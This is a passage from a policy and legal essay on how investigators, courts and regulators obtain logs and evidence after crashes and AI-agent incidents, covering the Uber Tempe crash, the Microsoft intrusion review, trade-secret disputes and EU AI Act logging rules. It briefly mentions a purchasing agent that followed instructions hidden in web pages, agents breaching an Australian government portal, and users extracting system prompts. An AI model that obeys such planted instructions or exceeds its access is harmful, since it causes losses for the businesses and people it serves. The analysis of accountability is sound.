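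In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board modelled on the NTSB to investigate hacking, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. Unlike the NTSB, the resulting Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel evidence and relied on companies to cooperate.

### What the Uber car recorded

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been difficult to avoid, even for a human driver, because Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows.

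The car's log showed that its sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber gave investigators data on the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At their request, it also supplied a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build this timeline:

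| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
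| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object that had not moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

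The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning during the delay. By the time it ended, the car could no longer stop within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard to soften a crash. Instead, the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg.

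The timeline shows the classification changing, but it would not have explained the crash on its own. Investigators also had to learn from Uber that each change erased Herzberg's previous positions, and why the software waited a second before responding. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have this kind of system documentation alongside an AI agent's activity log.

### How the log affected the finding of cause

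The NTSB still named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. A camera inside the car showed her looking down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Her phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

The log mattered more for what the NTSB called contributing factors. Without it, the operator's phone use and Herzberg's decision to cross there might have seemed enough to explain the crash. The log showed that the car also had several seconds to react but didn't use them because of Uber's design choices. Investigators found that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests without fully replacing it. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely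 checked the recordings that would have shown whether the remaining operator was watching the road. The NTSB blamed these failings on an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB was arguably generous to Uber in putting the operator first. Uber had built a car that depended on one person staying alert while the software did nearly all the driving, which people are bad at. But unlike the Miami jury in the Tesla case, the NTSB doesn't divide responsibility into percentages, and its recommendations to Uber were about the company's safety management.

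The investigators depended on Uber for much of their technical evidence. The group that studied the software consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director. When the NTSB asked whether Uber's later software changes would have prevented the crash, Uber ran the simulation itself. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This result is plausible, since Uber had fixed the problem of discarded positions, but Uber had an obvious interest in the answer.

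Still, the NTSB had other evidence to compare with Uber's account. The SUV had Volvo's factory-fitted recorders as well as Uber's equipment, and investigators could inspect it. Uber also gave them its records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. By contrast, the news publishers spent many months in court to get comparable evidence of how ChatGPT behaved with other users.

### What the NTSB can demand, and what victims get

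Section 1113 of Title 49 of the US Code lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If a company refuses, the board can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Section 1134 lets investigators enter an accident site and inspect related facilities and records, including electronic records. The board doesn't have to suspect a crime or wait for someone to sue.

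These powers make it harder for a company to control an investigation by agreeing only to certain questions, as OpenAI did with METR. But a victim can't use the NTSB's powers or tell it what to look for. The board also chooses which road accidents to investigate, so most people injured in road accidents get no help from it.

Companies take part in NTSB investigations through the party system. The investigator in charge can invite an organisation to join as a party if its staff or products were involved and it can provide technical experts, who work under NTSB supervision. The rules exclude lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Parties can propose findings at the end of an investigation, but they can't publish information from it without the NTSB's permission.

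The system gives investigators access to the people who understand the technology, and it can lead to quick repairs. NTSB investigators told Uber about several safety problems during their meetings. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB's final report, it had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's previous positions.

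Victims are at a disadvantage because the company under investigation sees evidence early and helps to interpret it, while their own lawyers and experts are excluded. If the Uber group had misunderstood the software, Herzberg's family would have had no expert present to notice.

The NTSB can remove a company from an investigation for breaking its rules. On March 23, 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla was a party to the investigation, but it published details that put the blame on Huang. In April the NTSB revoked Tesla's party status for releasing information before investigators had verified it. Tesla said it had decided to withdraw because the rules stopped it from informing the public. Either way, Tesla lost its role in the investigation but remained subject to the NTSB's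 subpoenas.

Section 1114 limits what the board can do with trade secrets. The board may give them to other federal agencies and congressional committees that ask for them, or disclose them in a court case under an order that keeps them confidential. It can also publish them to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to comment. A company therefore has less reason to fear that cooperating will expose its secrets, and the board, unlike METR's investigators, decides what to publish. Victims may not get some technical details. In the Tempe case, however, the NTSB published Uber's braking limits, its software version and the classification timeline, which is enough to understand what went wrong.

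Cockpit voice recordings get stronger protection. The NTSB can't release the audio, although it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. A court can allow a litigant to use more if a fair trial requires it. The rule exists largely to protect the privacy of pilots, who can't avoid being recorded at work. A developer would have a weaker case for similar treatment of an AI agent's chain of thought. It may contain a customer's private information, but investigators could redact that information instead of withholding the whole record.

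For victims, the most controversial provision is section 1154, which bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The rule makes it safer for companies to be candid and keeps jurors from simply adopting the board's conclusions. But because of it, a family suing Uber could not have shown a jury the finding that the company's safety culture was inadequate.

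The bar applies only to the board's report, which contains its conclusions. The NTSB's regulations treat investigators' factual reports separately, and the statute doesn't keep those out of court. A plaintiff could therefore try to introduce the Vehicle Automation Report, including the timeline, under the ordinary rules of evidence. The investigators can also testify about facts in a deposition, though they can't give opinions on who was at fault. The plaintiff can still demand the original log from Uber in discovery, since giving evidence to the NTSB doesn't make it confidential.

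Delay is probably the bigger drawback. The NTSB opened its public file on the Tempe crash in November 2019, almost 20 months after Herzberg's death. Families in Arizona generally have two years to sue over a death, so anyone who waited for the file would have had about four months left. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash, before they could have known what the log contained.

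### Microsoft and the missing logs

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens, the small files that Microsoft's email servers accept as proof that a user has already logged in. According to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the attack affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, as reported in Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

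The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes the board as a public-private partnership of government and industry experts, who served part-time and kept their regular jobs. Because the board was created by executive order, it could get subpoena power only if Congress passed a law. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2023) drafted a bill asking Congress to establish the board in statute. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's results and unresolved questions, but Congress didn't pass the bill.

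Microsoft cooperated anyway. It's a major government supplier, and refusing to explain how hackers had read a cabinet secretary's email would have been awkward. The board's April 2024 report was still harsh, finding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Like the NTSB in the Uber case, the board blamed the company's culture, specifically its attitude to security.

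The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct a public mistake. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that software saves when it fails. It then found no crash dump containing the key, and in November it told the board that the announcement was inaccurate. But it corrected the announcement publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would.

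Nobody could establish how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown the theft, because it kept them only for a limited time. Subpoena power would not have helped, since a company can't produce logs it has deleted. An AI board would face the same problem with logs that developers keep for only 30 days.

Many of Microsoft's customers lacked useful logs as well. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it paid for a more expensive licence that recorded when someone opened an email, and because its staff had set up an alert for unusual activity. Customers with cheaper licences didn't get those records, so they couldn't check for themselves whether the hackers had read their messages. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge and doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. The board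 recommended that all cloud companies include basic security logs by default.

The recommendation would suit AI agents too. A company that rents an agent shouldn't have to buy a premium plan to find out what the agent did with the company's money. Google's customer-owned logs are a step in that direction, but they don't include everything an investigator would need.

No statute barred victims of the Microsoft intrusion from using the Cyber Safety Review Board's conclusions in a damages suit, an advantage Herzberg's family didn't have. Federal evidence rules often allow findings from an official investigation in civil cases unless the other side shows they're untrustworthy. A judge could still have excluded the report, but the victims could have tried to put its strongest criticisms before a jury.

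According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, the Microsoft review was the board's third since September 2021. On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the board's. The members had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, and never published a report on it.

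### The bipartisan bill of November 2026

In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plan on November 18, after a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

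A statute would make a new board harder to disband than the last one, but it wouldn't guarantee independence. By law, the president can remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump nevertheless dismissed the agency's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

A new board's access to an agent's decision log would depend mainly on its subpoena power and on which incidents it may investigate. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a separate bill by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Markey's board could subpoena witnesses and would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, but the forged €200,000 invoice almost certainly wouldn't. The board would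 also examine near misses, which matters because nobody has been injured in them, so there is usually no plaintiff to demand the logs.

Like the NTSB, Markey's board would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years, with no more than three from one party. Under the bill, the board would not assign legal fault or liability, but that alone wouldn't necessarily keep its reports out of court. The NTSB has both a no-fault rule and the separate ban in section 1154. Lawmakers should leave out the ban if they want victims to be able to use a new board's conclusions. They could copy it if they want companies to speak more freely, and still let victims use the factual record.

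Other designs give the board less independence. A July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and have agency heads choose its members.

### The case for an AI accident board

The best argument for a board is that AI companies currently control most investigations of their own agents. Even METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent. Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their failures.

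A board could also ask questions that are hard to pursue in a lawsuit or a criminal investigation. Prosecutors look for a crime and plaintiffs look for evidence that helps their case, so neither has much reason to study a design flaw that contributed to an incident but probably broke no law. The NTSB could examine Uber's software, the operator's phone, the road and Arizona's regulations together, and it published the results for other companies to learn from.

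But a board can investigate only incidents it hears about. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. According to Johnson, OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. By then, some records an investigator would want could have been gone. The law would have to require companies to report incidents to the board, as it does for self-driving cars, and let the board order a company to preserve its logs as soon as it reports one.

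Some Republicans doubt that the country needs new law. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members at a December 2 House subcommittee hearing suggested current legislation might already provide suitable ways to enforce the rules against AI-driven attacks. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, described Republican complaints that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, while Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new safeguards.

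The Republicans have a point about enforcement, since Alabama and California subpoenaed OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure without a new statute. But these investigations look for violations of the law, and the states can keep what they learn confidential, so the investigations don't replace a public account of what an agent did and why.

### Too many incidents and too few experts

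A more serious objection is that there would be too many incidents to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished three reviews in about two and a half years, and the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash. The NTSB told a Senate committee that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018 and that it can investigate only a tiny fraction of highway crashes. AI agents carry out far more tasks than self-driving cars make trips, and most of their mistakes will be small, such as a wrong payment or a deleted file.

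An AI board would therefore have to be selective. It could investigate the worst incidents and those that reveal a new kind of failure, and leave routine losses to the courts. Using AI to read logs would help it take more cases, but people would still need to check the results, as METR found.

It would be hard to find people to do that. Markey's bill calls for engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. The people who best understand how frontier models behave mostly work for the companies that build them, which pay far more than the federal government. Others work for organisations, such as METR, that depend on good relations with those companies.

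The Cyber Safety Review Board had similar problems. Its regular deputy chair was Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. Another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, served as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review. A board with many experts can manage replacing one person, but half the members of an AI board might have worked for, invested in or advised either the company under investigation or its main rival.

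The board's choice of cases also raised questions. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies used a software update to get into federal agencies' networks. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A board with its own budget and a legal duty to investigate certain incidents would draw less suspicion that officials had steered it away from an awkward subject.

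The NTSB lets company engineers explain their system while a government investigator leads the work, which is probably the best available compromise on expertise. For AI agents, a board should go further than the NTSB did in Tempe and run the important tests itself. Its staff could rerun the agent's task on the developer's premises, using the model the developer provides. The staff should also choose which logs to examine, since OpenAI's first selection for METR missed most of the relevant activity.

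A board that worked this way could help even victims whose cases it never took. Suppose it investigated several large thefts in which the same purchasing agent had followed instructions hidden in web pages. The furniture manufacturer still wouldn't have its own log, but its lawyers could use the published facts to explain in their complaint how the agent had probably failed, which might be enough to get the case to discovery.

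## Trade secret claims against disclosure

A company that admits it has a log can still argue that the log is a trade secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that people in the field don't generally know or have easy access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US law uses a similar test. These laws mainly stop competitors from stealing information such as formulas and customer lists, and they don't give the holder a general right to withhold evidence.

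A company may cite trade secrecy to withhold records from an opponent in court or from an investigator, or to keep the public from reading what either of them obtained. A claim that succeeds against the public often fails against an opponent or investigator. For instance, if a judge lets a carmaker withhold a crash report from a newspaper, the victim's lawyers may still be able to get it.

### Refusing an opponent in court

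US courts rarely let a party in a civil case withhold relevant evidence just because it is a trade secret. The party withholding the material normally has to show that it is secret and that disclosure could cause harm. The other side then has to show that it needs the material. If both sides meet these requirements, the judge usually orders disclosure under a protective order. Criminal courts have handled trade secret claims less consistently.

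In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, New Jersey, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. The DNA on the revolver didn't meet the criteria for conventional analysis, so the state sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much more likely a given person is than a stranger to have contributed to a DNA sample. The program identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the gun.

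At the time, New Jersey judges held Frye hearings on new scientific evidence to decide whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers wanted TrueAllele's source code for that hearing. Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele and the state's expert witness, called the code a trade secret. He also said it had about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read. The trial judge refused the request in June 2020.

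In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It agreed that the code was a trade secret, but held that a defendant who shows a particular need for such code can have it under a protective order, along with test records, bug reports and change logs. In assessing that need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, how well the court can protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant factors.

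The court's main reason was that a program can carry out a sound method incorrectly. Cybergenetics had published its method, but no outsider had checked whether the code followed it. Perlin pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications. He didn't mention that he and others from the company had taken part in the studies. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies how technology affects justice, noted that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than all of the studies.

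The court also relied on the findings of earlier reviews. When New Jersey's highest court made the manufacturer of a breathalyser disclose its code, outside experts found significant errors. A review of a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions showed that the program didn't work as intended. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but this example is less certain because STRmix (2021) replied two weeks later that some claims about its software in the case's briefs were wrong.

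By the time of the appeal, the two sides disagreed less about whether Pickett's expert could see the code than about the conditions. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure wouldn't harm the state's case. The parties had proposed very different terms:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | By hand only, and the company keeps them | Notes, screenshots and short extracts of code |
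| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified |
| Tools | A computer for viewing the code, which the expert couldn't run | A stand-alone computer with any necessary software |
| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing products | Anyone with a commercial or employment interest in them |
| Penalty for a leak | An automatic $1 million, plus liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

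The company later let Pickett's expert keep his notes but held on to most of the other terms. He doubted that anyone would accept that liability, and he couldn't properly test a program he wasn't allowed to run. A company can therefore offer access and still prevent a useful inspection. The appeals court also wanted strong penalties, but imposed by a judge. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the court listed licence suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt.

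### A secret score at sentencing

Five years earlier, Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument in Wisconsin. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, a judge considered his "high risk" score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how the program weighted his answers, so Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how it was calculated.

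In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven Wisconsin Supreme Court justices ruled against Loomis. They reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score, and that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But they held that a score can't be the deciding factor in a sentence, and that judges must receive a written warning that the company keeps its weighting secret. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the program's developer said he hadn't designed it for sentencing.

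The New Jersey court had the better approach, even allowing for some legal differences between the cases. Loomis wanted a new sentence, and sentencing judges can consider material that wouldn't be allowed at trial, while Pickett wanted code for a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable. But although Loomis could correct a wrong answer on a questionnaire, he couldn't find out whether the program gave a correct answer far too much weight. A warning that nobody can see the weighting doesn't help a judge decide how much to trust the score.

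### Whether criminal courts should recognise the privilege

An evidentiary privilege is a right to withhold evidence from a court, like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer. Some states have one for trade secrets, usually with exceptions. New Jersey's doesn't apply if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In 2015 a state appeals court applied California's privilege and let Cybergenetics withhold the TrueAllele code from a man accused of murder.

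Rebecca Wexler's 2018 law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argued that criminal courts shouldn't recognise a trade secret privilege at all. Trade secret law protects companies from competitors, and a defendant isn't a competitor. A protective order can prevent leaks without hiding the evidence from the defence. Civil courts already trust such orders when competitors sue each other, so a privilege in criminal cases would treat people facing prison as less trustworthy than business rivals. It would also encourage companies to claim more secrecy than they need. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) went further and proposed adding a test of social harm to trade secret law itself.

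Defendants should be able to both read a program's source code and test the program. The best argument against disclosing the code is that reading it may be a poor way to find out whether the program works. A court could instead let the defence run TrueAllele on samples whose contributors are already known, which would test its accuracy without risking a leak that no penalty could undo. But testing alone wouldn't have been enough in Pickett's case, because a test reveals only the errors that its samples trigger.

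The reply is stronger for AI models. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so an expert would learn more from rerunning the model than from inspecting the numbers. But reruns cannot replace the log of the run that lost the €200,000.

### Refusing an authority

An American agency with subpoena power can normally demand trade secrets, and a federal statute makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal them without authorisation. Trade secrecy protects a company much better when access is voluntary, because nobody can overrule the company. OpenAI could therefore limit quotations from its agents' reasoning in METR's report.

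A dispute in Austria over a €10-a-month phone contract led to an EU ruling on companies' secrecy claims against individuals. A mobile operator turned down a woman, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate in 2019, but she still couldn't get a better one.

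The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used, in a form the person can understand. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data about them would have changed the result.

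Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a company that believes the requested information contains a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a national court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The CJEU also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret (Lawyers Week, *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

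This is a sensible way to handle secrets because the company no longer decides whether its own claim is valid. An authority with the underlying data can also check whether the explanation is true, which mattered in CK's case because the explanation contradicted the decision. But CK may never see the decisive material and would then have to trust someone else's reading of it.

The ruling wouldn't help the furniture manufacturer, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. It could help a self-employed carpenter if a purchasing agent dropped him from its list of suppliers without any human involvement and losing the work affected him seriously enough. He would be entitled to an explanation and a copy of his personal data, which might include some lines of the log, but he wouldn't automatically get all of it. The authority could demand more, because the GDPR gives it access to all the information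 it needs for its work. The EU AI Act has its own confidentiality rules for authorities.

### Keeping the public from seeing crash reports

Tesla gives crash data to investigators at NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, but asks the agency not to publish it. In March 2026, for example, it submitted data about eight crashes. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argued that publication would reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents.

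The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that a company gave the government. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, information can count as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. To withhold the information, the agency must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would cause harm. A crash report can therefore qualify for the exemption even if it contains no trade secrets.

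The Washington Post sued NHTSA for records about cars with driver assistance, including crash data. Tesla warned that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its systems, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. On March 25, 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's written accounts of its crashes and its hardware and software versions, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge also found that the agency hadn't justified withholding other carmakers' information, or Tesla's data on the conditions its system was designed for.

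The judge looked at how Tesla treats its own information, so it didn't matter whether other companies were more open. NHTSA had also routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, which counted in the company's favour because it had come to rely on those grants. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the more readily an agency promises secrecy, the easier that secrecy becomes to defend in court.

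In May, Tesla released the written accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* points out that every other operator of self-driving cars already published such accounts. Many of Tesla's contained nothing damaging to the company. In several crashes, another driver had hit a stationary robotaxi. In two others, a remote human operator had taken over a stuck car and driven it into a metal fence or a construction barricade.

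A competitor would probably gain little from learning that a city bus had scraped a stationary Tesla. The case for secrecy is stronger for the two crashes with remote operators, because they reveal a weakness that a competitor might exploit, but passengers and regulators have an even stronger reason to know about that weakness.

Tesla didn't extend this openness to its driver assistance systems. In September 2026 its reports on those crashes were still almost entirely redacted, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. The next month, Lambert (2026) matched one redacted report to a New Jersey crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. Exemption 4 limits what the government has to release. If Eastman's family sued, Tesla would have to answer their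 requests itself, and the exemption wouldn't prevent a court from ordering it to give them the full account.

### Separating secrecy from privacy

Companies often cite customer privacy as well as trade secrecy to oppose disclosure. In a November 2025 letter to NHTSA, Tesla argued that its whole submission should be kept confidential partly because it contained complete vehicle identification numbers, which could reveal who owned the cars. It repeated this argument in December and asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity".

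If a record contains vehicle numbers, that justifies blacking out the numbers, but not withholding the description of how the car crashed. In the Washington Post's case, the judge treated crash locations as a separate question under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. The privacy interest seemed barely more than minimal because the locations alone didn't identify anyone, but the judge wanted more information before deciding.

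The objections also differ in whom they protect. A trade secret belongs to the company, which can give it up, as Tesla did with the robotaxi reports. Privacy belongs to the people in the records, who may want disclosure even when the company doesn't. If a developer refuses to hand over the purchasing agent's log to protect its users, the manufacturer can point out that it is the user. The developer can remove the clerk's name and any other customers' details. If it still refuses, it is probably protecting its own secrets or avoiding embarrassment.

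### Which parts of an agent's log could be secret

Courts have not yet settled how trade secret law applies to most of the entries in an agent's log. Applying the usual test to the invoice fraud gives different answers for different lines:

| Entry | Could it be a trade secret? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Possibly the software firm's | The firm may have spent months refining it and kept it from customers |
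| Clerk's request | Not the developer's | The manufacturer wrote it |
| Invoice and forged page | Not the developer's | The manufacturer has the invoice, and the forger put the page online |
| Chain of thought | Plausibly the developer's | Developers hide it, and competitors could train their own models on it |
| Checks by the surrounding software | The code, but usually not the result | The code may be original; "supplier name found" reveals little |
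| Payment order and confirmation | No | The manufacturer and its bank both have records of the payment |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, so it can't claim those as trade secrets. A software firm that keeps its prompt private has a stronger claim, although users can sometimes get an agent to repeat its instructions. If many customers have already done so, the prompt may be too easy to obtain to count as a secret.

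The surrounding software could contain both valuable engineering and the mistake that caused the loss. If the software firm's filter compared only suppliers' names, not their account numbers, the manufacturer needs to see that rule. A court shouldn't treat a missing safety check as valuable just because a competitor would want to know about it.

Developers' trade secret claims are strongest for raw reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the chain of thought. A competitor with enough of this text could train a cheaper model to imitate the original. That takes many examples, so the reasoning from one run about one invoice would be of little use. The risk is more serious if a plaintiff asks for the reasoning behind thousands of other customers' payments, and a judge could reasonably set stricter conditions for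 disclosing it.

A developer might argue instead that the log as a whole is secret, since the EU definition can cover a particular combination of facts even when the individual facts are known. That argument might justify keeping the complete log from competitors, but not withholding the line that shows the payment, which a court can separate from the rest.

The manufacturer should therefore ask for the records of the payment, the page and the results of any checks without restrictions, and for the prompt, reasoning and relevant code under a protective order. The terms in Pickett's case show what to negotiate. The manufacturer's expert needs to copy passages, search the log with software and consult other specialists, and shouldn't have to accept unlimited liability. If the order lets only outside lawyers and experts read the reasoning, the manufacturer's managers may have to decide whether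 to settle without knowing why the agent paid, so they should ask the judge to let the expert give them at least a summary.

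## What authorities can demand under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a product regulator can often obtain a company's confidential records without suing it or suspecting a crime. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends this approach to AI. Its rules on logs cover "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

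### Which rules apply in December 2026

The rules on logs were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, now looks like this:

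| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most banned practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including incident reports | August 2, 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to investigate and fine those companies; national authorities' general powers | August 2, 2026 |
| Logging, retention and access to logs for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
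| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The start date for incident reporting on high-risk systems is harder to determine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, because the postponement did not cover that article. But under the amended Article 111, the Act binds the companies behind an older high-risk system only if they significantly change its design after the new logging date. Every hiring agent on sale today counts as older, so on a plain reading, nobody has to report an incident involving one until December 2027 at the earliest. The right to an explanation of a decision, which ComplexDiscovery lists among the rules that started in August, has the same problem.

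Article 111 could also exempt some products from the rules for years. If a software firm releases a hiring agent in November 2027, it can continue selling that version without keeping logs. The exemption may not last long, since firms often switch their agents to newer models, which could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

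Before then, an authority could still demand records under the EU's general product rules if it suspected an AI hiring agent of inferring candidates' emotions in interviews. The Act already bans software that infers people's emotions at work, and the Commission reads the ban as covering job interviews.

### What a hiring agent has to record

Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish retailer starts using an AI agent to screen job applications. The agent reads CVs, checks references through an outside service and rejects the weakest candidates. A German software firm built it on an American developer's model. Under the Act, the retailer is the "deployer" and the software firm is the "provider", meaning the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. A few months later, some rejected applicants suspect that the agent is turning down women over 50.

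The agent is high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system does too little to be risky, but not if the system profiles people, as this agent does.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs must help identify risks, let the provider track the system's performance after release, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

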